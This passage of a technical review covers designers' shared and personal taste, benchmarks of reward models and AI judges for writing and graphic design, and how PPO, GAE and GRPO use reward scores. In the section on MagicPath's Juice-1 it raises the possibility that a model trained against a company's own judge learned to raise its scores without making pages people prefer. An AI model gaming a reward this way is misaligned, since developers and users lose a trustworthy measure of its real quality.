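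The case for a shared order rests largely on how rarely the panels' votes formed cycles, which Zhu and colleagues take to rule out factions with different tastes. But two factions can disagree without producing a cycle. Suppose three designers rank the posters A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, D, C. The larger faction wins every vote, so the majority's order is A, B, C, D. Cycles never form when an odd number of voters splits into two factions, each following its own order.

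The average tau rules out one kind of faction. If two designers had exactly the opposite ranking to the other three, the average would be negative, and it was positive for every criterion. But factions that agree about a lot can still produce a positive average. In the example with the rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C, the average tau is 0.6 before noise lowers it.

Cycles were similarly rare for sushi and films, appearing in 11% of the sushi samples and 15% of the film samples, compared with 6% to 15% for the design criteria. Few people would conclude that everybody has the same underlying taste in films, so rare cycles are compatible with tastes that differ from person to person.

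Zhu and colleagues also found that one designer on each panel disagreed with the others more than anyone else did, across most criteria. That designer might have had unusual taste or might have judged less carefully, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

The best way to separate taste from noise is to ask people the same question twice, because people who don't agree with their own earlier answers can't be expected to agree with anyone else's. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* did this with artworks and faces in two sessions. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked. Their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87, and different people's ratings correlated at 0.79, so nearly all of the stable judgement was shared. For how dominant a face looked, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, which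 leaves much more room for personal standards.

Taste in voices seems to be even more personal. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, people's ratings correlated at only 0.49 with their own earlier ratings, so the ratings were very noisy. Of the variation that stayed stable, between 59% and 75% reflected personal taste, depending on the type of singing or speech.

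Neither design study included a proper retest. If Peng and colleagues' designers would repeat only 65% of their own choices, the 62.4% agreement between designers would leave almost no room for personal taste, but if they would repeat 90%, personal taste would explain most of the disagreement. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Das and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, reports that designers kept 92.7% of their choices when they saw the contested pairs again. But they could see their earlier answers and easily leave them unchanged, so the true figure is probably lower, by an unknown amount.

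### Models of one person's taste

If taste is personal, a model trained on one designer's judgments should predict that designer's choices better than a model trained on everyone's. Peng and colleagues tested this with UIClip, a model that scores user interfaces. They trained one copy for each designer, on 360 comparisons by that designer, and a pooled copy on all 20 designers' comparisons.

| Model | Comparisons used in training | Correct winner | Correct winner and strength |
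|---|---|---|---|
| UIClip without this training | 0 | 55.1% | 24.0% |
| Pooled, same amount of data | 360 | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| Pooled, all data | 7,200 | 57.5% | 41.2% |
| Personal | 360 | 60.2% | 34.4% |

The personal models did better at picking the winner, although the pooled model had 20 times as many labels. This is some evidence that individual designers have consistent tastes, but the gap is only about three correct answers out of each designer's 120 test pairs. The pooled model was better at predicting the winner and the strength together.

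The pooled model's data advantage was smaller than "twenty times the data" implies, because all 20 designers judged the same 360 pairs. It had more opinions on each pair but no extra screens to learn from. The personal models also needed the strength labels to beat it. When they learned only which screen had won, their accuracy fell to 57.2%, slightly below the pooled model's.

Copying the choice of another randomly selected designer would be right 62.4% of the time, which is more often than either kind of model was. This suggests that the models' main problem was recognising what designers see in a screen, so a better pooled model might catch up without any personal data.

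The follow-up by Peng and colleagues supports this. Their new method describes a new user as a mixture of the designers already in the data. It begins by giving every designer the same weight, then updates the weights after each answer:

new weight of designer d ∝ old weight of d × probability that d would give this answer

Suppose there are only two designers, each with a weight of 0.5. If the first had an 80% chance of giving the new user's answer and the second had a 40% chance, their weights become 0.67 and 0.33. The system chooses each question to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. To judge a new pair of screens, it finds similar pairs in the data and takes a weighted average of the designers' verdicts on them.

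With no answers from the new user, this method predicted 61.1% of choices correctly. Eight answers raised the figure to 62.0%, which is clearly a small benefit. Even with no personal data, the pooled model did about as well as the earlier personal models had done with 360 comparisons each. The two tests weren't identical, though, and UIClip without extra training also scored 1.4 points higher in the second.

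The researchers then tried the method on 12 new users. A language model generated 16 versions of each screen, and the system picked one for each user. Its picks won 60.4% of their comparisons, while those of a language model that had read the user's own description of their taste won 50.9%. This is promising for learning from choices instead of descriptions, but the researchers didn't test the same system without the eight answers, so it's unclear how much of the advantage came from personalisation.

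Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, found a similar advantage outside design. Experts scored about 300 product ideas on qualities such as innovativeness and market size, and their agreement on several of these, measured by alpha, was close to zero or negative. Language models predicted an expert's scores better when given examples of that expert's scoring than when given examples from other experts.

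Part of this advantage may come from learning how strictly each expert scores. Some experts gave consistently higher scores than others, and a model can learn that from a few examples without learning what the expert likes. Preference pairs avoid this problem because a strict judge and a generous one can still pick the same winner. Hirota and colleagues also report that the experts agreed more about which ideas belonged in the top half than about exact scores. However, they measured this by the overlap between the experts' selections, and two random halves of a list already overlap by a third on that measure.

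### The case for averaging

Average ratings can be very stable even when individuals disagree. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, one person's beauty ratings of images correlated at only about 0.40 with other people's. But when the researchers randomly split the raters into two halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976. Given ratings from enough people, a model can learn what people like on average.

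An average rating would serve most people well for faces, but much less well for art. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* gives the correlation between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's as 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, about 0.4 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks.

Averaging is also sometimes the only option. The jazz club prints one poster for its whole audience, so it needs the design that appeals to the most people. A new user of an app hasn't made any choices yet, so the app has to start from what other people liked. And averaging needs only a few judgements from each person, whereas Peng and colleagues needed about 90 minutes of each designer's time.

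Personal models are most useful when each person can get a different output and the disagreement between people is stable. Suppose 60% of users always prefer dark screens and 40% always prefer light ones. An averaged model that makes every screen dark will disappoint the same 40% every time, however much data it has, while a personal model could satisfy everyone. But if each user picks at random, choosing dark screens 60% of the time, a personal model has nothing extra to learn.

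On this evidence, it makes sense for most developers to start with a pooled model and adjust it for each user where the product allows. In the experiments so far, most of the performance comes from the pooled model.

### Whose judgements go into the average

An average rating also depends on who gave the ratings. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined the LAION aesthetic predictor, which developers used to select training images for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. They found that the predictor's training scores came mainly from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts.

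The researchers then ran the predictor on about 330,000 artworks. It gave its highest scores to realistic landscapes, city scenes and portraits by western and Japanese artists. A score of 6.5 is a common cut-off for high-quality images. Of 170 paintings by Antoine Blanchard, 168 reached that score, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. None of the Metropolitan Museum's images of Islamic, Egyptian or African art reached the cut-off either.

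The museum results could have a cause other than culture, since many of the images are photographs of objects, and Taylor and colleagues note that the predictor seems to favour flat, figurative pictures. But that can't explain the results for Picasso and Dalí, who are both known mostly for paintings. Anyone who uses the predictor as a general measure of beauty passes its particular taste on to their own model.

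The selected images were also skewed in subject matter. In the large set of web images the predictor filtered, captions mentioning women appeared above the cut-off more often than chance would predict, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people appeared less often.

Zhu and colleagues recruited all ten of their professional designers through one freelance platform, and all ten worked mainly in English. The designers may share the standards of commercial design rather than those of the people who will see the posters.

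### Taste changes over time

Personal and pooled models are both built only to measure taste that people already have. In *Why We Like Things*, Nguyen (2026) describes taste as something people develop. Her main example is nineteenth-century Britain, where politicians worried that French goods were better designed. In 1835 the politician William Ewart called on Parliament to spread knowledge of art and design among the public. The inquiry that followed led to publicly funded design schools and to museums such as the Victoria and Albert. The reformers disagreed about how to teach taste, but they all thought people could learn it.

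If they were right, a set of preference labels records people's taste at one moment. Someone who finds an unusual poster ugly today may like it after seeing more work in the same style. A personal model trained on today's choices would keep that style away from them, giving them less chance to learn to like it. A pooled model could do the same to a whole audience.

Taste can also shift within minutes. Peng and colleagues saw some people change their choices when the same or a similar pair came up again, perhaps because their attention moved between layout and colour. The researchers suggest giving less weight to slow, hesitant choices. That could help with momentary doubt, but slower changes in taste call for collecting new judgements from time to time and showing people some designs that the model doesn't expect them to like.

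## Can a reward model recognise quality, or only the absence of errors?

When neither of two outputs has an obvious fault, most of the reward models tested pick the one people prefer only slightly more often than chance. Models trained on judgements of the same kind of work do better. But accuracy on pairs is only a rough guide to how well a reward model will train a generator, because training also depends on how far apart the scores are and on which outputs the generator produces.

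### Judging writing without errors

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests whether models can judge writing when there are no mistakes to find. It contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in eight genres including poetry, fiction and advertising.

Two writing instructors outlined the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they had bad grammar, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative enough to publish). A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't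 very different.

Four scalar reward models, which give each text a single score, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen general-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, an older benchmark that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly teach reward models to detect errors.

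The comparison doesn't prove that, because the two benchmarks differ in more than their errors. A direct test would add mistakes to the losing texts in WritingPreferenceBench and measure how much accuracy rises. The choice of models also affects the averages. Nvidia built one of the four scalar models, AceMath-7B, to grade mathematics, so its trouble with poems is unsurprising. Some models did better than the averages suggest. RM-Mistral-7B was right on 62.6% of the English pairs, and the best judge, Doubao-1.5-Pro, on 68.7%. On 1,200 pairs, guessing would rarely score more than three points above or below 50%, so these models had learned something about writing beyond spotting errors.

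The pairs are also less closely matched than their description suggests. Length had a standard deviation of 1,802 among the winning English texts and 593 among the losing ones, which would be impossible if the two texts in each pair were nearly the same length. In Chinese, the median losing text scored only 1, which the scoring guide gives to texts with rigid templates or awkward wording. Some losing texts may therefore have had obvious faults, which would make the models' low scores harder to excuse.

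Accuracy also varied widely between genres. AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, while Skywork-Gemma-27B scored 81.8% on Chinese poetry and 21.7% on English scripts. The Chinese poetry scores rest on about 11 pairs, so 18.2% means two right answers and 81.8% means nine. Random guessing would produce a result at least that lopsided about 7% of the time, so we would expect one or two of the study's 21 models to get such a result by chance.

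The results for English scripts are harder to attribute to chance. There were only 23 pairs, but 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, and three got just four pairs right each. A judge that is wrong this often can tell the scripts apart, but it favours the ones the annotators liked less.

### The 81.8% result

Ying and colleagues' main positive finding is that generative reward models reach 81.8%. That figure belongs to one model in one language.

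| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% | 81.8% |
| Mean of these three generative models | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Mean of the four scalar models | 53.1% | 52.3% |

Across both languages, the generative models average 64.6%. Two of them with 7 billion parameters and the same general design differ by 24 points, so writing out reasons can't by itself explain the top score. Without the best model, the generative average falls to 58.1%, slightly below the 59.1% of the best scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B.

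The paper also contains some apparent mistakes. Its text gives 64.5% as the best generative result in Chinese, but its table has 73.3%. The English results for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-27B are the same in seven of the eight genres, and so are their averages and standard deviations. Two different models would almost never match this closely, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Leaving out one row raises the scalar average only from 52.7% to 53.5%. Despite these mistakes, the scalar average is still weak and one generative model's result is still strong, but there is little evidence that reasoning gives a general advantage.

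Other tests of the two designs disagree. Li and colleagues trained a generative reward model on screenwriters' choices between stories. They report 68.3% accuracy on experts' labels for their largest version and 64.5% for their smallest, which has 7 billion parameters, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry scorer. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle different preferences, found the opposite pattern. A scalar model scored 67.7% on writing, slightly better than on reasoning, while a generative one scored 62.4% on writing and 65.7% on reasoning. The writing samples averaged 1,454 tokens, the longest of any category, and the paper suggests that variations in phrasing and formatting across a long text may interfere with generative models' judgements.

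### Comparing human writing with machine writing

Language models wrote every text in WritingPreferenceBench, but judges can do much worse when a person wrote one of the texts being compared. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports an automatic evaluation method that was right on 94% of pairs of machine-written stories but only 54% of pairs with one human-written and one machine-written story.

Newer models still have this problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write sections of real academic papers, then had the same models judge them against the published originals. The judges preferred the machine-written sections in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judging set-up. Rubrics written by a language model also favoured the machine text, so a generator trained on such verdicts would learn to write more like a machine.

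The researchers then tuned the rubrics on a set of good human-written sections, and the new rubrics ranked human writing higher on papers not used for tuning. This is useful if the goal is to write like an expert. But the researchers assumed that the published section is better, and the tuned rubrics may partly detect human authorship instead of quality.

### Scorers and judges on graphic design

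Zhu and colleagues tested nine existing models on *TASTE*, their dataset of designers' preferences. Three were image scorers and six were vision-language models acting as judges. Each had to pick the design that most of a panel of five designers preferred. Accuracy ranged from 49.9% for the LAION aesthetic predictor to 54.3% for the HPSv2.1 scorer.

The judges suffered badly from position bias, the tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. Zhu and colleagues showed them every pair twice, with the images in opposite orders. If a judge chose the same position both times, the researchers treated its verdict as a tie worth half a point. That happened on 44% of pairs for the least biased judge and 87% for the most biased. A judge's overall accuracy is then roughly:

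accuracy = 0.5 × b + a × (1 − b)

Here b is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same position in both orders, and a is its accuracy on the rest. The largest Qwen judge, with about 32 billion parameters, had a b of 0.46 and an a of 0.57, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.54. The smallest, with 4 billion, had a b of 0.78 and an a of 0.63, which gives 0.53. The larger model was therefore much less biased towards one position, but its overall accuracy was only about 0.01 higher.

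Zhu and colleagues take the high values of *a* among the biased judges as a sign of stronger perception. A simpler explanation is that a strongly biased judge may choose against its preferred position only when the difference between two designs is large, so the pairs that count towards *a* would be easier to judge.

Models that judge writing can also choose an answer by its position. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared raw language models with versions trained further to be useful assistants. When judging which of two stories was more creative, every further-trained model failed a basic competence check that the raw models passed. Given scrambled text, some of the further-trained models kept choosing the answer in the same position.

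On *TASTE*, existing models did poorly both at finding errors in graphic designs and at judging their beauty. The best of the nine models scored only 57.1% on whether a design contained the right text, the criterion on which designers agreed most. The LAION predictor, which doesn't take the prompt as input, scored 41.1% on the same criterion. The best score on mood and tone was 59.0%.

These scores look better when compared with how often people agree. One designer predicts the majority of the other four only about 60% of the time, so a model can realistically score about ten points above chance, and HPSv2.1 scores around four points above. WritingPreferenceBench excluded many close calls, so people should agree more often on its pairs, which makes a score of 53% there a clearer failure.

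Zhu and colleagues' own small model reached 61.1%, even though *TASTE* has only 80 prompts per criterion, whereas HPSv2.1 was trained on more than 640,000 comparisons of AI-generated images. A small set of relevant judgements apparently helped more than a much larger set of less relevant ones.

There are reasons to discount the 61.1% a little. All the images came from the same four generators, so the small model may partly have learned which generator's style the designers liked. The researchers also tried several designs and reported the one that did best on the validation pairs. That design compares the two images directly instead of scoring each one. Most reinforcement learning requires separate scores, and the best version that produced them reached 58.3%.

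### When one company builds the model, the judge and the test

In December 2026 the design company MagicPath launched Juice-1, a model with 27 billion parameters that turns a short brief into a finished web page with its own photographs. MagicPath reports that 92% of Juice-1's pages were free of "slop", or generic AI design, compared with 67% for the best of four rivals (Sulat News, *MagicPath's Juice-1 design taste model, hands-on*, 2026).

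MagicPath chose the 23 prompts for this test and built the judge that scored the pages. The company says the judge agrees with expert designers 82% of the time about which pages are great and which are weak. That is an easier task than choosing between two good pages, so the figure isn't comparable with the 62% agreement between designers on pairs of app screens. Nobody outside the company can repeat the test, because the judge isn't available. If MagicPath also used the judge to train Juice-1, the model could have learned to get higher scores without making pages that people like more.

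Juice-1 made some ordinary mistakes in the reporter's own first trial. It ignored a request for four more pieces on a shop page and left checkerboard backgrounds on two product photos. Neither fault recurred in a second run.

Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) ranks models by blind human votes, which avoids relying on a company's judge, and uses briefs from real clients. Human-made designs won 74% of their contests and Claude Fable 5.2 won 73%, a difference well within the margin of error.

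### Why an accurate scorer can be a poor teacher

The tests so far count how often a reward model picks the better output, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores. Training makes an output more likely when it scores above the generator's average for that prompt, and the higher it scores, the more training tends to raise its probability.

Suppose the jazz club's scorer rates posters from 0 to 10. It ranks them all correctly, giving unreadable posters scores near 0 and posters A, B and C scores of 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2. But the club's generator never makes unreadable posters, so training can use only the tiny gaps between A, B and C. A scorer that gave them 5, 4 and 9 would have A and B the wrong way round, but it would push the generator much harder towards C, the best poster.

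Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this property as reward variance:

Var = ½ · E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )² ]

Here y and y′ are two outputs from the current policy for the same prompt. The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var^(−1/3). If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. This limit applies to people's true opinion of the outputs as well as to the reward model's score.

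To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, all on the same scale. They used a separate reward model as a stand-in for human judges. They trained the reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own outputs and outputs from an existing dataset, and made one more by compressing the stand-in's scores without changing their order.

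| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, while accuracy on the dataset's outputs correlated at −0.51. The negative correlation depends partly on including the artificial squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always a bad sign. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with improvement, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training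 goes on, because the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate model and can start to fall.

In the table, the reward model trained only on the dataset's outputs was the most accurate of the trained models on that dataset, but the least accurate on the policy's outputs, which differ from its training data and are the ones it has to score. A benchmark made from other generators' outputs could therefore lead developers to choose the wrong reward model.

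Some reward model errors can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified setting, the push on each output is its probability multiplied by the gap between its reward and the average reward. Suppose an excellent poster has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the mediocre poster gets a push of 0.37 and the excellent one gets 0.014. The policy can then stay on the mediocre poster for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre poster a low score, the policy would move straight towards the excellent one.

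Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy with the improvement it produced, measured with another reward model instead of human judgments. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Excluding ranking errors that were unlikely to do harm, according to their theory, usually raised the correlation, but not above 0.4.

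The same mismatch has turned up in creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs than judges that answered immediately. But when the judges supplied the training signal for online DPO, the models trained with the immediate judges scored higher. Those scores came from a larger judge that also answers immediately and belongs to the same model family as the judges used in training. The paper acknowledges that part of the advantage could come from this resemblance and not from readers' preferences.

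A generative reward model can also pick the better output for a bad reason, which may lead it to misjudge new outputs. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of the reward model's verdicts only weakly predicted the quality of the trained policy. A measure that also accounted for the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with the policy's quality on one benchmark.

In robotics, a reward model's accuracy seems to be a better guide to the results of training. *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between the two on simulated robot tasks. But it measured accuracy by how close the scores were to the correct values, which reflects the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

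Only the ranking matters when a reward model chooses among finished outputs. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model keeps the highest-scoring of several outputs from the generator, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however small the gaps between its scores. For training, developers need to check both accuracy and the variance of the scores on fresh outputs from the generator they plan to train. Razin and colleagues found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the language model being trained, so developers can't rely on a single leaderboard to choose one.

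## How does actor-critic reinforcement learning use the score?

Actor-critic reinforcement learning makes an output more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. The actor is the policy, which produces the outputs. The critic is a second network that predicts the actor's average reward. The standard version for language models is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Since 2025, many developers have replaced the critic with a comparison between each output and other outputs for the same prompt.

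### Raising and lowering probabilities

A reward model scores a finished output but doesn't tell the policy what to change. A language model also picks its words by a random draw, so training can't trace the score back through the draw to the model's weights. Policy-gradient methods get round this. For each output they need only a number for how good it was and the direction in which to move the weights to make it more likely. Lambert describes the update as the product of the two:

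change in weights ∝ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes output y more likely. A(x, y) is the advantage, which measures how much better the output scored than the policy usually does on that prompt:

A(x, y) = r(x, y) − V(x)

V(x), the value, is the current policy's average reward for prompt x. The critic's job is to predict it.

The jazz club's model produces posters A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. The average score is therefore 0.7. If the critic predicts this average correctly, the advantages are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, so training makes A less likely and B and C more likely.

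To see by how much, suppose that the model's only weights are three numbers called logits, one for each poster. The model takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total to get the probabilities. Over many samples, the average push on a poster's logit is its probability times its advantage. One step of size 1 has this effect:

| Poster | Probability | Advantage | Average push | New probability |
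|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The average score rises from 0.70 to 0.90.

Subtracting the critic's prediction doesn't change the average push, but it makes each sample much more informative. Suppose the reward model had given the posters the equally valid scores of 10, 11 and 12. Without a critic, a sample of A would push A's logit up by 5, while a sample of B would push it down by 5.5 and a sample of C by 6. These pushes still average −0.35, but it takes many samples to estimate that average accurately. If the critic predicts 10.7, the three pushes are −0.35, −0.15 and −0.65, so any single sample moves A's logit in the right direction.

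A number subtracted in this way is called a baseline. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen output leaves the average update unchanged, so if a critic serves only as a baseline, its errors make training noisier but don't bias the policy's updates.

### Which words earned the score?

A language model chooses its output one token at a time, and each choice counts as an action. (Image generators that work by gradually removing noise can treat each step of that process as an action.) The reward model usually gives a score only after the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the standard arrangement, in which the reward for token t is:

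r_t = (score, if t is the last token) − β · log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the text before token t. The log probability of a whole output is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole output.

In the poster example, the penalty has no effect on the first step, because the policy still equals the reference model. After that step, if β is 1, the penalty lowers poster C's score by 0.32 because C has become more likely, and raises poster A's score by 0.29 because A has become less likely. Once the policy reaches the ideal probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, every poster's score minus its penalty is 1.03, so every advantage is zero and training no longer changes the policy.

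When a reward comes long after the actions that earned it, working out which of them deserve the credit is the credit assignment problem. A critic can help by predicting the final score at each point along the way. The change in its prediction from one point to the next, plus any reward received in between, is the temporal-difference residual:

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The state s_t is the prompt plus the text so far. The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, though preference training often sets it to 1.

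Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analysed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up the current residual and the later ones, with less weight on those further away:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ) · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ, also from 0 to 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. Suppose the jazz club wants a blurb of three sentences, each of which counts as one action. The critic predicts a score of 0.7 before the model starts, 0.9 after a lively first sentence and 0.4 after a clichéd second one. The third sentence rescues the blurb, which scores 1.0. With no discount or KL penalty, the advantages are:

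| Sentence | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When λ is 0, each sentence's advantage is just the change in the critic's prediction, so the cliché gets a negative advantage. This is precise if the critic is accurate but misleading otherwise. When λ is 1, each advantage is the final score minus the prediction made before that sentence. The cliché then gets a small positive advantage, because the third sentence made up for it. Over many blurbs, the update is still right on average, even if the critic is poor.

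Values in between trade one problem for the other. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider systematic error worse than noise, because more samples reduce noise but can't correct an update that points the wrong way on average.

λ is harder to choose for long texts. If λ is 0.95, the final score's direct weight in the advantage of the first token of a 1,000-token story is about 10⁻²², so the critic's predictions are the only training signal for the early tokens. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing remedy that moves λ closer to 1 as outputs get longer. At one of the paper's settings, the final score keeps at least about half its weight at every token.

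### How PPO limits each update

Generating and scoring outputs takes a lot of computing, so developers want to use each batch for more than one update. The plain policy gradient doesn't allow this safely, because the advantages describe the policy that produced the batch, and repeated steps can push the new policy much too far. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) limit the benefit of moving away from the old policy. PPO maximises the average of:

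min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), where ρ = π_new / π_old

The ratio ρ shows how much more likely an action has become since the policy produced the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. A common value of ε is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

The single step on the posters raised C's probability from 0.20 to 0.28, a ratio of 1.38. PPO wouldn't have prevented that step, because the ratio was 1 when it began. But C would have no effect on further updates from the same batch, because its ratio is above 1.2 and raising it more wouldn't improve the objective. The same goes for A, whose ratio has fallen to 0.75. B's ratio is 1.16, so B would still have an effect.

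Taking the minimum lets PPO correct mistakes. If an update had made C less likely, the unclipped term would be smaller, so training would keep pushing C's probability back up however far it had fallen.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task, clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best of several penalties on the distance from the old policy averaged 0.74. The objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, because it scored far below the random policy on one task.

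In preference training, clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that produced the current batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole run. Without the penalty, many small clipped updates could still move the policy far from where it started.

A full round of PPO for a language model goes as follows:

1. The policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts.
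2. The reward model scores each output, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.
3. The critic predicts the reward at each token, and GAE turns the rewards and predictions into advantages.
4. The policy takes several small steps on the clipped objective, and the critic takes steps that reduce the squared error of its predictions.
5. The updated policy writes the next batch.

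### The critic's difficult job

PPO keeps four models in memory:

| Model | Job | Does it change during PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (actor) | Writes outputs | Yes |
| Critic | Predicts the reward at each token | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores finished outputs | No |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | No |

The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It also needs more memory than a frozen model of the same size, because training it requires storing gradients and optimiser state.

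The reward model and the critic both turn text into a number, but the reward model scores a finished story, while the critic predicts from an unfinished one how good the story will be if the current policy completes it. The right prediction for a dull opening might be high if the policy writes well and low if it writes badly, and that prediction changes as the policy improves.

The critic also has little to learn from. For a story of 1,000 tokens, it makes 1,000 predictions, but apart from the KL penalties there is only one score to check them against. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this can make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

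Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, found that ordinary critics perform poorly. They trained critics with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed language model would solve a maths problem from a partial solution. To get the success rates to compare against, they had the language model finish each partial solution several times and averaged the results. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones. When they repeated the training ten times at each size, accuracy also varied sharply between runs.

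The researchers suggest that predicting a value can take more computation than a single pass through a network allows. They instead use a critic that writes out its reasoning before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10. It also receives information about the policy, such as its size and recent average reward. This critic was more accurate and led to better results in maths training. Even GPT-5 predicted poorly without enough information about the model it was assessing.

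These results may not carry over to creative writing. One wrong step can ruin a proof, while the quality of a story probably builds up more gradually, which might make it easier to predict. But a critic for stories has to predict the score from a learned reward model, whose errors may follow no obvious pattern.

### Replacing the critic with a group of outputs

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, applies the reward for the whole output to every token in it. It can subtract any baseline from that reward. A natural choice is the average score of the other outputs for the same prompt, which REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses.

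Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, keeps PPO's clipped objective but calculates the advantage from the group's mean and standard deviation:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r)

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Suppose the policy makes four posters and they turn out to be A, A, B and C. Their mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83, which gives these advantages:

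| Poster | Score | Exact critic | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.70 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| A | 0 | −0.70 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.51 |

All four methods rank the posters in the same order and give them the same signs. GRPO's division puts prompts with large and small differences in score on a similar scale, though it can magnify noise when the scores are nearly equal.

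Dropping the critic saves memory and removes a network that is hard to train. *DeepSeekMath* adds that comparing a group of outputs for the same prompt suits reward models, which usually learn from such comparisons. A reward model's scores for different prompts can differ by an arbitrary constant. A critic has to learn that constant for every prompt, but subtracting the group's mean score removes it.

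GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training objective, so the advantage depends only on the reward model's scores.

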